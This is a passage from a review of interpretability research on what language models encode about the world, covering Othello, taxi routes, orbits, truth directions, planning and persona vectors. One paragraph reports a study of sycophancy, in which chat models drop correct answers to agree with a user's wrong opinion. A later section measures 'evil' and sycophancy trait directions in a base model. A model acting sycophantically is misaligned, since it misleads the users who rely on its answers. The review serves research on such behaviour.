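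The researchers found something similar for legal moves. Of the 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, about three-quarters had a neuron in the later layers that detected them almost perfectly, usually together with other patterns that allow the same move. But switching off one of these neurons changed the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percent on average, so many neurons must contribute to each prediction. The researchers also could not rule out that the network has a more general method.

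Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network sometimes had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the right board, and that this became more common towards the end of the game. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Editing the encoded board still worked in these endgames, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

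The editing results still show that the network represents the board and uses that representation, however it computes it. But the local rules undermine the idea that prediction led the network to learn the rules of Othello in a compact form, as a programmer would write them. The board representation may be more orderly than the rules that produce it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as separate concepts and finds structure that the directions for different squares have in common.

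### Belief states

In Othello, the moves determine the board position, but most text leaves the state of its source uncertain. The best possible predictor would therefore assign a probability to each state the source might be in. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls this set of probabilities a belief state and looks for it in small transformers.

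Their training data came from hidden Markov models, the random processes with unseen states that Xie and colleagues assumed in their account of in-context learning. One of their examples endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three states: about to emit a 0, about to emit a 1, and about to emit a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an arbitrary point should give each state a probability of 1/3. Now suppose the first digit is a 0:

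| State before the digit | Probability | Chance of emitting a 0 | Product | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to emit a 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | About to emit a 1 |
| About to emit a 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| About to emit a random digit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | About to emit a 0 |

The products add up to 1/2, the total probability of seeing a 0. Dividing by this gives the new belief, which is 2/3 for "about to emit a 1", 1/3 for "about to emit a 0" and nothing for the random digit. In general, if $\eta$ is the belief as a row of numbers and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from each state to each other state, then

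$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf 1$, adds up the products.

After reading "01", the observer knows that the next digit is random. Its odds are even, as they were for the first digit before the observer had read anything. But the observer's beliefs at these two points differ, because after "01" the digit after next has to be a 0. A network that kept only its probabilities for the next token would lose information it needs one step later.

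A belief over three states is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-number residual stream to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even for the 80 percent of inputs held out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

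In Mess3, different beliefs give different next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only its own predictions could produce a similar picture. A second process avoids this problem because many of its 36 beliefs give the same odds for the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2=0.95$) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2=0.31$). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

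Shai and colleagues did not edit these activations, so their results show that beliefs can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses those beliefs in its computation. The processes they studied had at most five states. Real text would involve far more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a network would have to compress its beliefs somehow.

A model can represent the world more compactly by tracking independent things separately. Five independent variables with three possible values each have 243 combinations, so a belief (a probability distribution) over all the combinations takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained networks on five independent processes merged into a single stream of tokens, and found that the networks kept a separate belief about each process, in nearly perpendicular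 parts of the residual stream.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A small Google model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight directions at a time. A hidden variable with eight values arranged in a ring set the direction. It kept each value for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring one. A new transformer trained only on the text encoded part of the ideal observer's belief about the variable ($R^2=0.49$). A probe on the transformer identified the current value 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent by chance.

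A comparison model trained on text in which the variable jumped at random among the same eight directions still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents. So most of the fit comes from recognising which direction currently influences the text, and only a small part from having learned how the variable moves over time.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Networks can do well on probes and still fail as models of their domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The pickup and dropoff points came from real taxi records, but the routes between them were generated as shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, or random walks.

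All three networks almost always predicted a legal turn. But Vafa and colleagues argue that this is a weak test, and give the example of a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the grid is full. On a grid 1,000 rows high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without keeping track of anything, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They proposed comparing whole continuations. For every state $q$ of the true system and every sequence $s$ that leads to it, a network that has recovered the system should satisfy

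$$L^{\text{network}}(s)=L^{\text{true}}(q),$$

where $L$ is the set of continuations that are allowed. Two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination must therefore allow the same further turns. In practice, the researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1 percent. They also tested detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

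| Training routes | Location probe correct | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips, but it handled detours very poorly. No taxi in its training data left the shortest route, so its predictions for what to do after a detour had no effect on the loss.

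Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map stayed much closer to Manhattan. The incoherent map is puzzling because this was the network that handled most detours well.

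The training data mattered in Othello too. On the same kinds of test, Othello-GPT did well when trained on random games and badly when trained on championship games. Championship games cover only a narrow part of the possible games, just as shortest routes cover only a narrow part of the possible routes.

### A good map and a poor sense of place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the activations from visits to it and subtracting the overall average. Using these directions, they identified the taxi's location with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections.

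The network also uses the directions. In 200 test cases, the researchers subtracted the direction of the taxi's real location and added that of another intersection near the destination. The network chose the correct turn from the new location 93 percent of the time. It never made that turn without an edit, and made it 8 percent of the time when the edit used randomly chosen intersections. The network represents streets less completely. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and gave the network a legal turn, the correct next intersection showed the largest increase for 77 percent of streets.

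Beckmann and colleagues attribute the incoherent routes to the network's mistakes about the taxi's location. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true location gets weak, the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest, and the network may output a turn that doesn't exist at the true location. The signal gets especially weak when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. These conditions hold at 0.1 percent of the moments in training-like rides but 5.4 percent of those in the test that produced the map.

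If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the true location should help:

| Test of the random-walk network | Before | With a stronger location signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success when 75% of turns are the least likely legal ones | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Same place, same continuations | 52% | 69% |

The repair removes about two-thirds of the failures on ordinary rides but only a quarter of the failures on rides with detours. Uncertainty about location is clearly part of the problem, though this particular repair leaves much of the problem unsolved.

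The finding also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the location at fewer than a fifth of intersections, and almost none of the rides with forced detours succeeded. Both networks did have usable information about the direction of the destination, which may be enough for trips without surprises. Beckmann and colleagues suggest studying the separate abilities involved, such as storing a map, tracking position on it and choosing a route, which fits the evidence better than asking whether a network "has a world model".

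### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's knowledge carries over to new tasks. Their example is the step from Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' paths as ellipses, to Isaac Newton, who explained them with a law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

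They then finetuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which according to Newton is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit the predictions found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. With a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found Newton's law every time.

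The comparison is somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass cancels out of the equation for its motion, so positions alone contain very little information about it. The strange formulas also shouldn't be read as laws that the network applies, because the search program always returns some formula, however badly it fits the data. But missing masses can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which a network that used Newton's law should at least have included.

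Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa and colleagues split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training the embeddings of neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those of distant ones. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe of the embeddings recovered the coordinates only roughly ($R^2\approx0.86$). Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

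Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, with the coordinates as ordinary numbers and some noise added to make the networks robust. Good predictions followed, but what linear probes could read depended on how many past positions the network could use:

| Positions available | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

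A little algebra makes sense of this. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, the acceleration is approximately

$$\mathbf a_t\approx\frac{\mathbf r_{t+1}-2\mathbf r_t+\mathbf r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

A network given only the last two positions must compute the acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict the next one. A network given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise and gave better long-range predictions, so the prediction objective favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

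A network can therefore fail to learn Newton's law and still have a correct model of orbits, though that model is less useful for questions about force. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based networks would do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation. Their probes show what the networks encode but don't test whether the networks could use it for a new task.

### New tasks in Othello

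Vafa and colleagues tried a similar transfer test on Othello. They finetuned networks on small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, then checked whether different games leading to the same board got the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70, and one without pretraining scored 0.71. Pretraining improved this score for four other kinds of network, but it made all five kinds worse at telling different boards apart.

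The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues finetuned a network to write out the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They conclude that such networks recover just enough of the board to predict what comes next.

This result may be consistent with the probes, even though they read nearly every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on up to 3.5 million games labeled with the true boards, while these finetuning datasets were small and their labels arbitrary. Finetuning may pick up other features of the moves even if an accurate board is available. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained single networks on games with different rules. Board directions found for one game could edit the board in another about as well as that game's own directions. Tasks can thus share a board, at least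 when a network has trained on both.

A network can group states by their legal moves and still encode the rest of the state. The random-walk taxi network also groups intersections that allow the same turns, yet Beckmann and colleagues could tell nearly all of them apart. The grouping also made the network's mistakes about location less harmful, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

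## What models trained on ordinary text encode about the world

Unlike a game of Othello, web text comes with no record of the true state at each step, so researchers pick something they can look up, such as the latitude of a city, and test whether a language model encodes it. The evidence differs a lot from one kind of content to another:

| Content | Evidence from base models | Evidence that models use it |
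|---|---|---|
| Places and dates | Probes succeed | Changing single neurons alters some predictions |
| Truth of simple statements | Probes succeed | Editing activations reverses verdicts of true and false |
| Facts about people and things | Researchers located them in GPT models | Researchers also edited them |
| Beliefs of characters in stories | Behaviour only | None from the largest comparison |
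| Words planned in advance | Behaviour only | Interventions work, but on post-trained models |

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave base Llama-2 models tens of thousands of names of places and people, one at a time, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these recordings to predict where each place is or when each person died, then tested the probes on other names. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in locations or death dates that the probes accounted for.

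| Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for a place's coordinates in the prompt barely changed the probes' accuracy, so the models seem to encode a place's location whenever its name appears.

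A probe could score well even if the model has no map, though. If the model had a separate direction for each country and nothing relating the countries to each other, a probe trained on real coordinates could still attach the right latitude and longitude to each direction. The map would then be in the probe. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. For the 70B model, this share rose from 7 percent to 16 percent when the place's country was left out, compared with 50 percent by chance. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the map is in the model, because directions for larger regions could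 also explain the result.

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracks the release dates of artworks, with a correlation of 0.77. When they fixed it at different values and gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for a song, a film and a book. Switching off another neuron hurt the model's predictions most in passages such as one calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". So the model uses these neurons. But they did not shift a city's representation along the probe's directions and check whether the model then gave the city a different climate or different neighbours, which would be equivalent to flipping a disc in Othello-GPT.

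*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models whose activations arrange dates more neatly along a line tend to do better on tasks such as date arithmetic and time-zone conversion. This is a correlation, and more capable models may simply have both neater timelines and higher scores.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They used three sizes of Llama-2, under the names Meta gives to the base versions, and short uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

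$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Language models can encode something about whether a statement is true, beyond how probable it is as text. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and probability is 0.85. For negated statements it is −0.63, because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell probable text from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in sets like the negated one.

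The directions carried over well to new topics in the larger models, 13B and 70B. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy. The directions carried over less well to negated statements. In one middle layer of the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the direction for their negations, and the two lined up only in later layers. In the same model, the direction from false to true statements for "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than", while in the 70B model the direction was the same for both.

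Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models partly encode how closely two things are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says that Paris is in France or denies it, so a probe that picks up association fails on negations. Training the probe on statements and their opposites mostly fixes this problem.

For the intervention, they showed the models two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then asked them to label a new statement about a Spanish word. They added $\theta$ to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled a false statement TRUE as confidently as a true one, or a true statement FALSE as confidently as a false one.

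| Direction learned from | Method | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction learned from geography changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses a fairly general feature. In the second row, the two methods classify statements about equally well but find directions with very different effects, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how strongly its direction affects the model's verdicts. In the third row, a direction for plausibility alone also changed many verdicts, perhaps because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on these statements. This makes the results harder to interpret as evidence about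 truth. The experiment covers only explicit verdicts, not ordinary continuations, and because the statements are uncontroversial, it can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one possible reason why predicting text would reward a model for encoding whether statements are true. True statements tend to appear near other true statements. Suppose 90 percent of texts come from careful writers, who are right 95 percent of the time, and the rest come from careless writers, who are right half the time. The probability that a statement is true is then 0.93 if the one before it was true and 0.71 if the one before it was false. A model can use this difference only if it encodes whether the first statement was true.

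Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text with this property. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction, which lowered its loss on later tokens. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained models. Their argument resembles Andreas's example of the encyclopedia with several types of author. It also suggests that the direction tracks what reliable texts say, which matches the truth only where those texts are right.

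### Retrieving facts about entities

A model can produce many facts from a name, including a city's coordinates. The last token of "Columbia University" is an ordinary word that contains no information about New York, so the network has to add the location as it processes the name. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much Llama-2-7B adds. A probe on the embedding of a name's last token predicts latitude with an $R^2$ of 0.49, and averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens raises this only to 0.53. By layer 24, the $R^2$ reaches 0.88.

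Gurnee and Tegmark summarise earlier research by Meng, Geva and their colleagues on where this happens. In early and middle layers, the part of each layer that processes every token separately outputs information about the subject, typically at the last token of its name, and later tokens can then use that information. Meng and colleagues studied GPT models without post-training and edited facts as well as locating them, so this is one of the better-supported cases of base models both encoding information and using it. A model may get from a name to a fact but not from the fact back to the name. The section after next explains this limitation, which is called the reversal curse.

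In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the other end of the process, where the answer reaches the output, in three chat models answering multiple-choice science questions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question, then on the same question with the letters of two options swapped, and copied activations at the last token from the first run into the second. Copying had almost no effect up to layer 16. At layer 17 it changed the model's answer back to the original letter, so the choice appears quite suddenly at that layer.

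When the user stated a wrong opinion, that opinion reached the last token around layer 12, before the model settled on an answer. Switching off a small set of attention heads that carry the opinion removed most of the resulting errors and barely reduced ordinary accuracy, so the correct answer was evidently still available. But because the prompt listed the options, these experiments mostly show how a model selects an answer and provide little evidence about how it stores one. They also don't establish whether base models select answers in the same layers.

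### What characters in a story believe

A story can require a reader to keep track of two versions of events. In one example, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. When David comes back, he thinks the wine is in the garage. If he had been there when Marta moved it, he would think it was in the fridge.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, 20 of them base models, on 192 such passages. Each passage stopped just before the location, and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the two possible words. Every passage mentioned both locations twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so counting words or repeating the most recent one would not help.

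In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably towards the object's original location when the character had not seen it being moved. A shift is a weaker result than a right answer, because a model can favour the same location in both versions, but less strongly in one. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. The best models reached 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for 613 people who each read one passage.

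The base version of OLMo 2 13B and its post-trained versions were among the best models. Across the whole sample, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 points higher accuracy, while instruction tuning made no significant difference. Whatever ability these models have therefore seems to come mainly from pretraining. Seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, all responded to what the character knew, but none exceeded 73.4 percent accuracy.

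Models and people were both more likely to give the original location after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the", and the effect was equally large in both. People often write "thinks" when the thought is wrong, and a model can learn that pattern from text. Keeping track of who saw what is harder to learn this way. Trott and colleagues found that no model's probabilities fully explained how much people's answers depended on the character's knowledge.

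The researchers measured a single next-word prediction in models that are now well behind the best, so the results don't show what a current model can do, especially one that reasons before answering. They also didn't look inside the networks. Barenholtz mentions a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues decoded characters' beliefs from activations, which is evidence that models encode those beliefs but not that they use them.

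### Why predicting one token can reward planning

The loss scores one token at a time, which might seem to leave no reason to look further ahead. But the next token often depends on what comes after it. In English, "an" is right only if the following word begins with a vowel sound, so

$$p(\text{an}\mid x)=\sum_{w\ \text{takes "an"}}p(w\text{ follows the article}\mid x).$$

Suppose a sentence begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. The correct probability for "an" is then 0.7. A model that has no information about the noun can only use how common "an" is in general.

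Training also rewards preparation more directly. Later tokens read from earlier ones through attention, so the activation $h_s$ at position $s$ affects the loss $\ell_t$ at every later position as well as its own. Backpropagation adds all these effects together:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s}\propto\frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_s}+\sum_{t>s}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}.$$

The first term rewards whatever helps with the very next token. The sum rewards computing something now that only pays off later.

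Activations can also contain information about later tokens by accident. A network that recognises a recipe in order to predict "flour" also makes "oven" easier to predict twenty words later, even though it computed nothing for that purpose. Finding "oven" in the activations with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network was preparing for it. An intervention can show that the network uses the information at later tokens, but not why it computes it. A cleaner test would be to train a second network without the sum in the equation above. Anything only the first network encodes would be preparation.

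Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a different standard, based on what a representation causes. By their definition, a model plans a word if its representation of that word causes it to write the word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already encode "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" with or without the representation, so this doesn't count as planning by their definition.

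One experiment shows how easily a probe can mislead. Researchers gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second that introduces an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in the better cases, including Llama-3-8B. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that token with those from another prompt, the model wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10 percent of the time. Other tokens may have carried the choice, but the information the probe found clearly did not determine it.

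### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test used 458 descriptions like the one about financial records, given to instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" even when "an" was correct, and only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of those cases.

To see how, the researchers broke the activations down into features, directions that each tend to respond to one concept. Before the 14B model wrote "an", features for "accountant" were already active, and they fed into other features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had wrongly written "a" made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not have this effect. Most of the effect disappeared when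 the researchers froze everything between the noun features and the output, so the noun features promote "an" mainly through the computation in between rather than by directly resembling it.

A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and so have nothing to plan. A second task makes this less likely. After a sentence in which four of five dogs leave, the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" because the number will be 1. Small models wrote "are" and then correctly wrote "1", so they could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

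The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions by behaviour alone:

| Task | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "an" where it is right | Consistently better from 1.7B upwards | Slightly worse |
| Writing "is" where it is right | Never reliable | Reliable in the larger models |

Base models could do the subtraction as well. Hanna and Ameisen think the difference comes from the training text, since the first task looks like ordinary prose and the second like the arithmetic that instruction tuning emphasises. The result on "an" is hard to explain unless pretraining already teaches models to anticipate the noun, but the researchers did not edit a base model's activations to confirm this.

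This kind of planning reaches one word ahead, and the loss from predicting the article is enough to train it. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. The 14B model completed about 60 percent of couplets with a proper rhyme. Changing the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second, but the words in between led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku does build a line towards a chosen rhyme, so this limit may be specific to these smaller models.

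Pretraining may limit how much models learn to plan ahead. If a model fails to predict "an", the training program still gives it the correct "an" before the next prediction, which makes "accountant" easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which could reward planning more strongly.

### Statistics of text or facts about the world

Barenholtz objects that most of these probing results could be obtained without a model of the world. He repeated the tests on places and dates with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name.

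| Source of the numbers | Latitude ($R^2$) | Median error, places | Year of death ($R^2$) | Median error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Static vectors can predict where places are fairly well because language varies with geography. For example, the names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities. Knowing only a place's country is nearly enough to predict its location, since a predictor that put every place at the average position of its country would have an $R^2$ of 0.96, higher than Llama-2's.

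Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics take the shape of maps and timelines. Static vectors $w_i$ and $w_j$ roughly satisfy

$$w_i\cdot w_j\approx\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often two words appear near each other and $P_iP_j$ is how often they would by chance. Suppose that this depends only on how far apart two words are in time. For the four seasons, let the right-hand side be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these products, and they lie on a circle in the order of the year. Karkada and colleagues prove the general result and find the predicted shapes in large language models too, with months in a circle and years along a curve.

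Their work also contains the best reply to Barenholtz. When they deleted every case of two months appearing together from Wikipedia's statistics, the months still formed a circle. This is because the seasons affect how often a great many other words appear near each month. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". So a model that has learned the statistics of text may also have learned about the world.

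This reply is as good a reason to say that static word vectors represent the seasons as to say that a language model does, so it can't show that a language model does anything more, but other results can. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has the same average word vector as the sentence with the numbers swapped, but the first is false and the second is true. The larger Llama-2 models separate such pairs, which averaged vectors can't do. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle from layer to layer, whereas static vectors stay the same whatever the prompt.

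Even on places, Barenholtz's results are better for Llama-2 than his summary suggests. His probes ordered places within a country poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 for latitude, but getting those small differences right barely improves the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. When he removed everything that identifies the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation rose to 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after he also removed what static vectors could predict. So the model encodes some within-country geography that fixed word associations don't supply.

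When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, probes on every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average position, so the probes could not extend what they had learned to new regions. He accepts that his comparison can't rule out world models, and it doesn't cover the interventions. Those results are harder to explain his way, because if a direction learned from sentences about cities contained only the vocabulary of geography, we wouldn't expect it to change the model's judgments about Spanish words.

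## What base models encode about speakers, dialogue and the AI assistant

Novels, interviews, film scripts and forum threads contain many conversations. A model can more easily predict the next line of a conversation if it encodes whose turn it is and what that speaker is like.

Suppose two people take turns posting in a thread, one blunt in 80 percent of posts and the other in 10 percent, and a model has no information about which is which. If the first post is blunt, the odds are 8 to 1 that the blunter person wrote it. The chance of another blunt post is then 72 percent when that writer posts again and 18 percent when the other person replies. A model that didn't track whose turn it was could do no better than predict the average, 45 percent, which is also the best forecast without the first post.

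*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything a speaker writes. People may write formally at work and casually to friends, but they respond to each situation consistently, so persona and situation together predict what they will write. Marks and colleagues describe a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this story requires a model of what both characters want. A plausible story is only weak evidence of such a model, but researchers have also looked for speakers' traits in the activations of base models.

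### Finding a trait in a base model

The most detailed study is *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, May 2026), which examined Olmo 3 7B at 17 points during its training. It looked for directions corresponding to four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. The paper calls these directions persona vectors, though each one captures a single trait and a persona would combine many.

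A chat model will act out a trait when a developer's instructions ask for it. A base model may not follow instructions, so the researchers used a character called Alex:

1. They wrote five pairs of descriptions. In each pair, one Alex has the trait and the other has the opposite trait.
2. After each description they added the start of a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and the model continued it. There were 20 situations.
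3. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers kept only those that passed on both.
4. They averaged the residual stream at one layer over the continuations of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other.

The result is a direction $v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$, the same kind of difference that Marks and Tegmark used for true and false statements. To test it, the researchers added it to the residual stream while the model continued 20 neutral situations that they had not used before:

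$$h\leftarrow h+c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the residual stream vector in the model being tested. That length changes during training, so scaling by $\mu$ makes a given $c$ give the same relative push at every checkpoint.

### Early in pretraining, then slowly refined

Working directions for these traits appeared within the first 0.22 percent of Olmo's pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. At earlier checkpoints, the model either wrote incoherently or failed to express the trait, so the method had nothing to average. The model may therefore encode these traits earlier, before it can write well enough for the method to find them.

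Some traits appeared earlier in pretraining than others. The direction for "evil" had roughly its full effect by 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still had little effect at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because crude malice is common online and easy to imitate, while a joke depends on a subtler sense of what people expect.

The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean identical and two random directions would be close to 0. The similarity then rose steadily, with the largest increases early on. In the continuations, evil characters became more sadistic over the course of pretraining, and sycophantic ones became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect.

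The average effect of adding a direction is modest. The researchers checked this for the evil trait, using three kinds of text both to find the direction and to test it on the finished base model. Without steering, the average evil score was between 1 and 2 out of 100. The table shows how many points each direction added:

| Direction found from | Tested on descriptions of Alex | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
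|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of Alex | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |
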